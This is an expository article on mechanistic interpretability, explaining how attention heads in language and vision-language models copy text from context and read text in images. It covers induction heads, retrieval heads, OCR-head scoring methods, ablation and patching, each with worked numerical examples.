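# Attention heads that copy and read text in vision-language models

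## How a vision-language model turns an image into text

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. Given a photograph of a receipt and an instruction to transcribe it, the model writes out the words on the receipt, a task known as optical character recognition (OCR). Training sets the model's numerical parameters without anyone programming the individual steps, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the model performs the task. The field of mechanistic interpretability attempts this by dividing a network into components and measuring what each one contributes.

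Attention heads are components that move information from one place in the input to another. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, proposed that certain heads specialise in reading text from images. They called these OCR heads and distinguished them from retrieval heads, which copy words out of text. Later work disputes the separation. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, argue that the two groups largely coincide, while Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, argue that OCR heads put into words whatever a piece of the image contains, whether or not it is text. A picture with the word "bike" written across it can illustrate most of the machinery needed to follow the dispute.

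### From pixels to visual tokens

Feucht and colleagues made each test image by placing a random English word over a photograph. They prompted the model with "Transcribe the word in this image." and began its answer with "Word:", so that its next output should be the word itself. When the word in the image is "bike", Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from Alibaba, outputs "bike".

A vision encoder turns the image's pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). A projector, which papers also call an adapter, a connector or a merger, then converts those vectors into the format that a language model takes as input. The language model, called the decoder, generates the text.

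The encoder cuts the image into square patches, in order from top left to bottom right. In the simplest arrangement, each patch yields one vector. In an example from Baek and colleagues, a 294 × 196 pixel image with patches 14 pixels wide yields 21 × 14 = 294 vectors. Many models then reduce the number of vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a projector that compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one. According to *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read long texts as images, this model family uses 16-pixel patches, so an 896 × 896 image starts as 3,136 patches and reaches the decoder as 784 vectors. Google's Gemma 3 reduces the number by a larger factor, averaging 4,096 patch vectors into a fixed 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

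The vectors that the decoder receives are the visual tokens. Each covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels in Qwen3-VL and 56 × 56 in Gemma 3. From here on, "patch" means the area that one visual token covers. Patches do not line up with letters. A patch holds several characters in small print but only part of a character in a headline. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so a visual token may contain information about its neighbours, and part of the text recognition may be complete before the decoder starts.

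In the Qwen2.5-VL models, the image vectors then enter the decoder's context in the same way as text embeddings, the vectors that stand for pieces of text (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) keeps track of layout by giving each visual token separate position codes for height and width. It puts a marker before and after the image, so a 224 × 224 picture takes up 64 visual tokens plus two markers. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them at the image positions in the decoder's first three layers. Other architectures, such as Flamingo and CogVLM, feed visual information directly into the language model (*Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, 2024), but research on OCR heads has worked with models that add visual tokens to the context.

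### What one attention head does

The decoder keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at the position of each visual or text token. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in, so the stream holds the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Only the attention heads carry information between positions. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 in all.

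A head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. When the image comes before the instruction, the vectors at the image positions therefore cannot depend on the instruction. They are the same whether the user asks for the word or the background colour, so the model can select the relevant patch only at the later text positions.

Let i be the position from which the model is about to predict a token, and let j run over the positions up to and including i. Write x for the residual vector at a position, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the head's four matrices, which are fixed after training. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a computation that comes to this:

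qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q (the query), kⱼ = xⱼ W_K (the key), vⱼ = xⱼ W_V (the value)

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

To score each available position, the head takes the dot product of the query at position i and the key at that position, then divides by the square root of d, the length of these vectors (often 64 or 128). The softmax function in the second line turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one; m runs over the same positions as j. The head then uses these weights to average the values, and the output matrix W_O converts the average into a vector oᵢ that the model adds to the residual stream at position i.

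Suppose there are only three positions: a patch of foliage, the patch with "bike" on it, and the colon after "Word", where the model will predict the next word. Let d be 4, so √d is 2, and let the query at the colon be (2, 0, 2, 0). For readability, the last column shows only how much each position's contribution, after the value and output matrices, favours the words "bike" and "tree".

| Position | Key | Score (dot product ÷ 2) | Attention weight | Contribution to "bike", "tree" |
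|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage patch | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.047 | (0, 3) |
| Word patch | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 0.936 | (5, 0) |
| Colon | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 | (0, 0) |

The head outputs the weighted sum of the last column, which is 0.936 × 5 = 4.68 in favour of "bike" and 0.047 × 3 = 0.14 in favour of "tree".

Queries and keys determine where a head looks, while the values and the output matrix determine what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable, meaning that once the weight on a position is given, the effect on the output depends only on the vector at that position. In the toy head, exchanging the keys of the foliage and the word moves most of the attention to the foliage, so the output becomes 0.23 for "bike" and 2.81 for "tree". With the original keys restored, we can instead replace only the value at the word patch with one from a second picture, which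 has the word "tree" in the same spot. The new value contributes (0, 5). The attention weights are the same as at first, but the output is now 0 for "bike" and 4.82 for "tree".

A real model computes keys and values from the same residual vector, so changing the pixels alters both. To separate the two effects artificially, Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights frozen.

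### From the last vector to a word

After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual vector at the colon by an unembedding matrix, W_U. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The final vector is a sum of everything the components have added, so each logit is also a sum of their contributions, apart from a normalisation step. Researchers can therefore calculate how much one head adds directly to the logit of "bike".

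Suppose that without the toy head the logits are 1 for "bike", 1 for "tree" and 3 for "the", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The head changes them to 5.68, 1.14 and 3, which gives "bike" a probability of about 93%. Under greedy decoding the model takes the token with the highest logit, so it writes "bike". It then appends that token to its input and runs again for the next one. Feucht and colleagues kept only words that form a single token, so "bike" takes one step. Longer words often split into several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens* that one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Transcribing a page can take hundreds of such steps, and the heads recompute their attention at each one.

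The model normally applies the unembedding matrix once, at the end, but a researcher can apply it to any internal vector of the right length to see which words score highest. This technique is called the logit lens. For a vector a, Feucht and colleagues define it as softmax(W_U norm(a)), where "norm" is the model's own final normalisation. They apply it to the output of individual heads just before the model writes its answer. If "bike" gets a high probability, that head is adding a vector that points towards "bike".

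The readings need some caution. Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. In some models the method yields nothing plausible at intermediate layers. *MicroLens* (2026) lists two successors that try to correct for this. The tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, and the J-lens uses an average measure of how the top layer responds to small changes in lower layers.

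### Why a picture of attention is not enough

Researchers often display attention as a heat map over the image. A bright spot on the letters of "bike" shows only where the head attends. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. If the word patch in the table contributed (0, 0) instead of (5, 0), the heat map would be identical, but the head would contribute nothing to "bike". A head may also be redundant. If a second head had the same output as the first, the model would write "bike" with either one alone. For such reasons, Huangfu and colleagues use attention only to find candidate heads, and test separately whether the model depends on them.

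The most direct test is ablation, which means switching a component off and measuring the damage. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. In the example, the logits fall back to 1, 1 and 3, and the model writes "the". Later layers may never have received such an input in training, so some of the damage can come from the unusual input itself. Mean ablation instead substitutes the head's average output over many inputs, which removes what is specific to this image and keeps what the head always adds. Feucht and colleagues average over 1,000 of their word images. The choice between zero and mean ablation can affect how important a head appears.

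Ablation can overstate or understate how much heads matter. Removing almost any large group of heads hurts a model somewhat, so the damage means little unless it is compared with the damage from removing other heads. Removing an important head can also have little effect if another head already does the same work or if later components compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair.

Patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs on two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first run records the model's internal vectors for the Eiffel Tower prompt. The second confirms that the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and position with its counterpart from the first run. If the answer changes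 to "Paris", that vector was sufficient, in this context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere.

The same design works with two pictures that differ only in the word they show. Swapping a head's entire output mixes the WHERE and the WHAT, since the head may have attended to different places in the two pictures. Value patching avoids this by holding the attention weights fixed and replacing only the values at chosen positions, as in the toy example's switch from "bike" to "tree". After ablation has shown that a model needs a head, value patching can show what content the head passes along.

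### Heads and circuits

Much of this literature uses the word "circuit". In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a minimal subset of interconnected components that performs the computation for a task. Their components include attention heads and single neurons inside the MLPs. They test a proposed circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's performance remains. They accept the smallest circuit that keeps more than 80% of that performance.

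A list of heads falls well short of that. In the "bike" example, it would leave out the earlier components that shaped the query at the colon so that it matched the key at the right patch, and the later components that used what the head wrote. Finding those connections takes further work, such as path patching, which replaces the signal along one route between components and leaves the other routes unchanged. In practice, the term "circuit" is used more loosely. Huangfu and colleagues write of a "retrieval-and-copy circuit", although they identify and intervene on a set of heads.

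## How language models copy text from their context

A text-only language model often has to repeat part of its prompt, such as a name, a line of code or a clause from a contract. Researchers had identified attention heads that do this copying before anyone searched for OCR heads, and the methods for finding OCR heads borrow from that work.

### Induction heads

The simplest kind of copying continues a sequence that has already occurred once. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the heads that do this. Suppose the prompt is "plum seven door glass plum seven", with one token per word. The pattern suggests that "door" comes next. Two heads in different layers produce that prediction together:

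1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The vector at "door" now also records that "seven" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "seven" that matches any key recording "seven" as the preceding token. The key at "door" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
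3. The induction head's value and output matrices pass on the identity of the attended token, which raises the logit of "door".

Once the model has written "door", the same steps give "glass", so the model can repeat a passage of any length. The mechanism needs at least two layers, because the induction head can find "door" only after a head in an earlier layer has marked it with the word that came before it. It also works for any words, unlike a memorised table of common word pairs.

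Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of that token (copying). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, measure the first behaviour on a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same sequence without its last token:

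prefix-matching score = 1/(s − 1) × Σᵢ A(s + i, i + 1)

Here A(s + i, i + 1) is the attention weight from the i-th token of the second copy to token i + 1 of the first copy, which is the token that should come next. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. The tokens are random so that the model cannot know the phrase from training.

Olsson and colleagues also made the broader proposal that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to use context, or "in-context learning". They measured it by how much better a model predicted the 500th token than the 50th. In 34 models that they followed through training, this ability improved sharply during the same short period in which induction heads formed. Ablations supported the proposal for small models without MLPs, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

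Later evidence supports the copying mechanism. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences and set the output of their induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted at chance level, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

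The evidence for the broader claim is weaker. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models on few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives solved examples followed by a new case. Performance depended mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. Because some heads score high as both induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced performance about as little as removing random heads did. They attribute most of the disagreement with the 2022 result to its metric, which measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, a different ability from solving a task from examples.

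Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model while leaving out of the training loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Yet it did nearly as well (19.5% against 20.6%) on 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as completing "Egypt" with "Cairo" after two other countries and their capitals. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, it did better than the normally trained model (22.1% against 15.1%).

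Copying can compete with the correct answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with made-up words. In the prompt, "big" adds the ending -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model must give the form for many big wugs. The rules produce "wug-or-nak", but copying the endings of the nearest example produces "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied form and eight the correct one. Disabling heads that favoured the copied form shifted the balance between the two forms, but the copying models still could not construct the correct one.

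### Retrieval heads

An induction head relies on a repeated cue, but a question about a long document may share few words with the sentence that answers it. The model then has to find the passage another way before copying from it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads involved and named them retrieval heads.

The researchers used a test called needle-in-a-haystack, in which the experimenter hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. One needle was the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked that the model could not answer from its own knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt. They ran about 600 tests on each model, using three sets of needle, question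 and haystack, with 20 text lengths per set and 10 insertion points per length.

While the model writes its answer, a head earns a hit for a token if its strongest attention falls on a position inside the needle, and the token at that position is the one the model is writing. The retrieval score is the share of needle tokens for which the head earns a hit:

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens that the head copied. Take a needle of five tokens, "eat lunch in Dolores Park", which the model reproduces correctly:

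| Token the model writes | Where the head attends most | Hit? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| lunch | "eat" in the needle | No, wrong token |
| in | "in" elsewhere in the haystack | No, outside the needle |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | Yes |

The head scores 3/5 = 0.6 on this test. If it scored zero on three further tests, it would average 0.15 across all four. Only the position with the strongest attention counts, so a weight of 0.2 is enough for a hit if every other position gets less. Like a heat map, the score does not show what the head outputs.

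Wu and colleagues counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In each model they examined, across four model families, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% always scored zero. A model's retrieval heads mostly stay the same after further training.

To test whether the models depended on these heads, the researchers switched off increasing numbers of the highest-scoring ones. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Switching off random heads did far less damage. As the researchers switched off more retrieval heads, the errors changed from incomplete answers, such as mentioning the sandwich but not Dolores Park, to fluent but made-up ones, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. A third kind of error, copying from the wrong part of the haystack, also occurred in intact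 models when their retrieval heads attended to the wrong place.

Switching off retrieval heads also hurt performance on more ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct questions about recent news articles supplied in the prompt, and reported drops of 9.2% and 23.1% in F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. On reasoning benchmarks, switching off these heads had little effect when the model answered at once, but a much larger one when it wrote out intermediate steps. A model that reasons in writing has to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps.

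### What replications changed

The basic result has replicated in newer models. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid random five-character passphrases in public-domain books and found that 4% to 9% of heads in four models qualified as retrieval heads. Switching off the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect.

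The heads selected depend partly on the detection method. Bayram mainly used a quicker score, based on where a head attends just before the answer begins, and compared it with a stricter one based on attention while the model writes the answer. Of the heads that either method selected, both selected only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. Researchers also choose the cut-off. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept 0.1 for Llama-3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3. They found that retrieval is spread more evenly across heads in some models than in others.

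The set of active heads also varies from one token to the next, which a fixed list doesn't show. Wu and colleagues had already found that 12 heads in a version of Llama-2-7B were active in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same hit criterion separately to each token that a model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads scored a hit per step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. In Qwen3-8B, the text-only counterpart of Qwen3-VL-8B, the average was 20 heads per step, and 415 of 1,152 scored a hit at least once.

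Lin and colleagues then switched off, at each step, the heads that had just registered a hit. This hurt Llama-3.1-8B's performance more than switching off the same number of heads from the top of the fixed ranking. The comparison favours the step-by-step selection, because they chose those heads after seeing which ones had found the right token. Still, the result shows that a top-20 list leaves out many heads that take part in copying particular words.

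### Retrieval without an exact match

The retrieval score requires the attended token and the written token to be identical. This works when a model has to repeat a passphrase, but a model may also have to paraphrase a passage or draw a conclusion from it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki", a person whom the context connects with the Eiffel Tower. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add a vector that points towards "Yuki". The head has retrieved the answer, but its retrieval score for that token is zero.

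Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, avoid the matching requirement by measuring attention from the question. For a question q and the set D* of passages that contain the evidence, a head h scores

QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) × Σ A(t → u), summed over every token t in q and every token u in D*

where A(t → u) is the head's attention weight from t to u. If a question has four tokens, and the head gives the right passage 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of its attention from each in turn, the score is 1.0/4 = 0.25. The researchers average this over a set of examples and call the top heads query-focused retrieval heads. The method needs no answer, only a label for the relevant passage, and 70 examples of realistic questions about long chat histories were enough.

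In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score. Switching off the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while switching off Wu and colleagues' 32 heads caused a much smaller decline. The smaller decline is surprising at first because the needle test rewards exact copying and supplied the data used to find Wu and colleagues' heads. The query-focused heads may help locate the passage while the model reads the question, and the heads that copy tokens may depend on this step. Zhang and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

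They changed both the scoring rule and the test data, so they measured the effect of each separately. When they used the original retrieval heads to pick out relevant passages, they found 81.5% of them. Switching to the new score on the same needle data raised this to 83.4%, and also switching to realistic questions raised it to 85.6%. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving how models handle long contexts, uses the query-focused heads because they generalise well across tasks. The score also suits images because it does not need a matching text token, and *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language models.

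Gema and colleagues score what a head contributes to the correct answer instead of where it attends. In the notation used earlier for a single head, position j contributes

φⱼ = aᵢⱼ (vⱼ W_O) · u

to the logit of the correct token, where u is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The score adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts those from an equal length of other text. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. A ranking by attention would prefer the first head.

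Gema and colleagues tested their method on questions that share no wording with the needle. Qwen3-8B initially scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Replacing the queries of the method's top 50 heads with average queries lowered the score to zero, while doing the same to the top 50 heads by Wu and colleagues' score lowered it to 0.292. Arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed near normal. The method had a less consistent advantage over a version that kept the needle-against-background comparison but used attention weights instead of contributions. That version did about as well in two of six models, and better in Gemma-3-27B when they ablated 20 or more heads. Ablating the heads found by contribution also damaged literal copying in five of the six models, so the heads for literal and non-literal retrieval are not cleanly separate groups.

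### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the "plum seven door" example. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens. Similarly, a person can copy a sentence letter by letter or by understanding the words and writing them out again.

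To distinguish heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word, the researchers patched the output of one head at a time. In their example, the word is "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". The second prompt keeps the second half but replaces the whole first half with different random tokens, so it contains no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers took a head's output from the first prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the second. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w". A head that carried only the next token would have supplied "w", so if "ax" becomes more likely, the head probably carried the whole word. For token copying, they ran the same test with random tokens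 throughout and measured the effect on the probability of the very next token.

The two scores picked out largely different heads in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The heads also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the top token heads attended to "window" and the top concept heads attended to "ane", which fits earlier evidence that models gather a word's meaning at its last token.

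Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words, followed by the beginning of a parallel list, and ablated each group of heads. In Llama-2-7B the results were as follows:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy drops |

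The model can still copy English words after either ablation because both routes can copy them. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave a less clear result in Pythia-6.9B.

With its top 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B began paraphrasing sentences it was supposed to repeat. For example, "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, instead wrote a one-line expression intended to do the same thing.

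The concept heads appear to carry information that is independent of language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

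The two routes are harder to tell apart when every word is a single token, because token heads may then also help with tasks such as translation. The "bike" images use only single-token words, so either kind of copying could produce a correct transcription.

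## Scoring heads for reading text in images

The retrieval score counts a hit when a head attends to the same token that the model is writing. This test does not work for images, because a visual token is not an entry in the vocabulary and cannot be compared directly with a text token such as "bike". A score for reading therefore needs another way to decide whether a head has attended to the right visual tokens.

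Baek et al. and Huangfu et al. check whether the head attends to the part of the image that shows the characters. Feucht et al. check whether the head's output points towards the correct word, regardless of where the head attends. Li et al. measure how much attention goes from the question to the evidence before the model writes anything.

### Checking where a head looks

Baek and colleagues started from two text tests: the needle-in-a-haystack test and a simpler passkey test, in which a long text contains a number that the model has to report. They drew the text as images, between 2 and 12 per test, so they could calculate the exact coordinates of every character in the answer. The model gets only the images and the question. For each head and each test, the scoring works as follows:

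1. Draw a box around every character of the answer. If the model shrinks the image, shrink the boxes by the same factor.
2. Compare every patch with every box by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together. A patch whose IoU with any box is above 0.1 is an evidence patch.
3. For each token that the model writes, find the position with the head's strongest attention. The head earns a hit if the token belongs to the correct answer and the position is an evidence patch.
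4. Divide the number of answer tokens with a hit by the number of tokens in the answer. The result is the head's OCR score on that test.

Each character needs its own box because IoU falls when two areas differ greatly in size, even if one lies entirely inside the other. For example, a ten-letter word might measure 140 × 28 pixels, with each letter taking up 14 × 28 and each patch 14 × 14. A patch that lies inside one letter's box has an IoU of 196/392 = 0.5 with that box, but only 196/3920 = 0.05 with the box for the whole word.

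| Comparison | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch inside a box around the whole word | 196 | 3,920 | 0.05 |
| Patch inside a box around one letter | 196 | 392 | 0.5 |
| Patch lying half on one letter and half on the next | 98 with each | 490 | 0.2 with each |

If one box surrounded the whole word, each of its 20 patches would fall below the 0.1 threshold. The word would then have no evidence patches, and every head would score zero on it even if the model read it perfectly. When each letter has its own box, these patches easily pass the threshold, as does a patch that straddles two letters.

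The threshold still requires characters and patches to be roughly similar in size. When one lies inside the other, the IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger, so a character can pass only if its area is more than a tenth and less than ten times that of the patch. A visual token in Qwen3-VL covers 1,024 square pixels, so a letter of 8 × 12 pixels inside that area gives an IoU of 0.09, which is too low. Several such letters in the same patch also fail, because the method compares each box separately. The scoring can therefore miss small print that the model reads.

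Baek and colleagues computed the score over 1,200 tests and required an OCR head to score above 0.1 in at least 10% of them (120) and to average above 0.1 over all 1,200. The average is nearly always the harder condition to meet. A head that scores 0.5 in 200 tests and zero in the rest meets the frequency condition but averages only 0.083. Because no test can score above 1, a head needs hits in more than 120 tests to average above 0.1. If the answer has fewer than ten tokens, as a short passkey does, a single hit gives a score above 0.1 on that test, so any head that meets the average condition also meets the frequency condition. The frequency condition could matter only for longer answers, where a head might collect many very low scores.

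This rule is looser in one respect than the retrieval score it is based on, because the evidence patches cover the whole answer. If a head attends to the last digit of a passkey while the model writes the first, that still counts as a hit. In the text version, attending to the wrong word of the needle does not count. A head can therefore get a high OCR score by attending to the general area of the answer without tracking the current character, which is a reason for caution when comparing the numbers of OCR heads and retrieval heads.

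### Scoring a full transcription

When a model transcribes everything in an image, the evidence patches for the whole answer would cover all the text, so a head could score a hit by attending to any of it. Huangfu and colleagues therefore gave each token its own evidence patches. They studied three models built for OCR (GLM-OCR, MinerU2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6) and two general models (Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B). They used 400 samples each of running text, tables and formulas from OmniDocBench, a benchmark of document pages, and kept only outputs that finished within a length limit. For text, the limit was 96 tokens for the OCR models and 128 for the general ones, so the text samples were passages, not full pages.

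The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the model transcribe the sample freely, always taking the most probable token.
2. Feed exactly the same tokens back through the model and record every head's attention at each step.
3. Align the transcription with the reference, character by character, and mark the stretches where they match exactly. Score a token only if all its characters lie within one such stretch.
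4. Collect the token's evidence patches, using the same IoU threshold of 0.1 for each of its characters.
5. Record a hit if the head's strongest attention, among all the positions it can read, falls on one of those patches.

The second step, called replay, feeds the model's own transcription back into it. Teacher forcing, a simpler method, would feed in the correct transcription. But if the model had misread an early word, every later step would then follow text it had not generated, and its attention might differ from its attention during the original transcription. The researchers checked the replay by testing whether the model again predicted each token it had originally generated. It did at every position for text and at about 99.96% of positions for formulas.

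The third step excludes the model's reading errors from scoring. If a receipt shows "48.50" and the model writes "43.50", the "3" has no correct place in the image for a head to attend to, so the method skips it and scores the digits that match. If the model's vocabulary contains "43" as a single token, the method skips the whole token because only half of it is right.

Scoring also excludes markup, counting only the contents of table cells and the visible symbols of formulas. The models write tables in a markup language such as HTML and formulas in LaTeX, so much of the output is tags, braces and commands that don't appear on the page.

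The effect of giving each token its own evidence is easiest to see with a short number. Suppose the model correctly writes the passkey "4071", one token per digit, and the digits are far enough apart that no two share a patch:

| Digit written | Head's strongest attention | Hit under Baek's rule | Hit under Huangfu's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Patch with "4" | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | Patch with "4" | Yes | No |
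| 7 | Patch with "7" | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | First token of the prompt | No | No |

The head scores 0.75 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second, stricter rule, which requires the head's attention to move with the text.

For sample i, let C be the number of hits and G the number of visible tokens in the reference. With N samples, the scores are

sᵢ = Cᵢ / max(Gᵢ, 1)

average OCR score = (1/N) × Σᵢ sᵢ

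activation frequency = (number of samples with sᵢ > 0.1) / N

The "max" only prevents division by zero. As in Baek and colleagues' method, a candidate OCR head needs an average score above 0.1 and an activation frequency of at least 0.1. For many comparisons, though, Huangfu and colleagues take the 20 heads with the highest averages, whether or not they meet the thresholds. In Qwen2-VL-2B, before any OCR tuning, only eight heads met both thresholds for formulas, so at least 12 of the top 20 heads for formulas missed one or both.

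Because G counts all visible tokens, including those the model got wrong, the score also depends on the model's accuracy. If a sample has 100 visible tokens and the model writes 80 correctly, a head that finds the right patch for 60 of those 80 scores 0.6, even though it succeeded on 75% of the tokens where a hit was possible. If further training raises the number of correct tokens to 95 and the head still succeeds 75% of the time, its score rises to 0.71. This hardly affects the ranking of heads within one model, but a higher score after training does not necessarily mean that a head has become better at finding text.

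### Whether different samples give the same heads

A ranking based on a few hundred samples could depend on which pages they came from. To test this, Huangfu and colleagues split the 400 samples for each task into three folds and ranked the heads separately on two of them, A and B, which had 160 samples each. They kept the remaining 80 samples for later ablation tests. All samples from the same source page went into the same fold.

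The two top-20 sets shared at least 19 heads in all nine combinations of three specialised models and three tasks. In GLM-OCR, which has 256 heads, two random sets of 20 would share about 1.6 on average. Teacher forcing gave similarly stable rankings in GLM-OCR, the only model with reported results for this method, with rank correlations above 0.99 between the folds (1 would mean an identical order).

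The lists of top-20 heads for text, tables and formulas were also similar. The three lists shared 11 heads in GLM-OCR, 14 in PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and 16 in MinerU2.5.

This rules out a lucky choice of pages as the explanation for the rankings. It does not show that the heads matter for reading, because a head that consistently attended to the current character would rank near the top every time, even if it contributed nothing to reading.

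### Checking what a head writes

Feucht and colleagues score heads without looking at their attention at all. Just before the model transcribes the word on one of their photographs, they apply the logit lens to each head's output and read off the probability of that word. Averaged over images, the score of a head is

(1/N) × Σₓ softmax(W_U norm(oₓ))[wₓ]

where oₓ is the head's output for image x, wₓ is the word in that image, and the square brackets pick out that word's probability. The researchers used 1,024 images. A head that gives "bike" a probability of 0.6 on one image and "tree" a probability of 0.2 on another averages 0.4 over the two.

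This method requires no boxes, patches or IoU threshold, so small print and uneven patch sizes don't complicate the scoring itself. It also tests whether the vector the head adds is related to the word, which a hit doesn't test.

In these models, however, the normalisation step rescales each vector to a standard length before the comparison with the vocabulary. Two heads whose outputs point in the same direction therefore get practically the same score, even if one output is a hundred times longer and so influences the answer far more. The contribution score of Gema and colleagues, described above for text, avoids this problem by keeping the length of the output.

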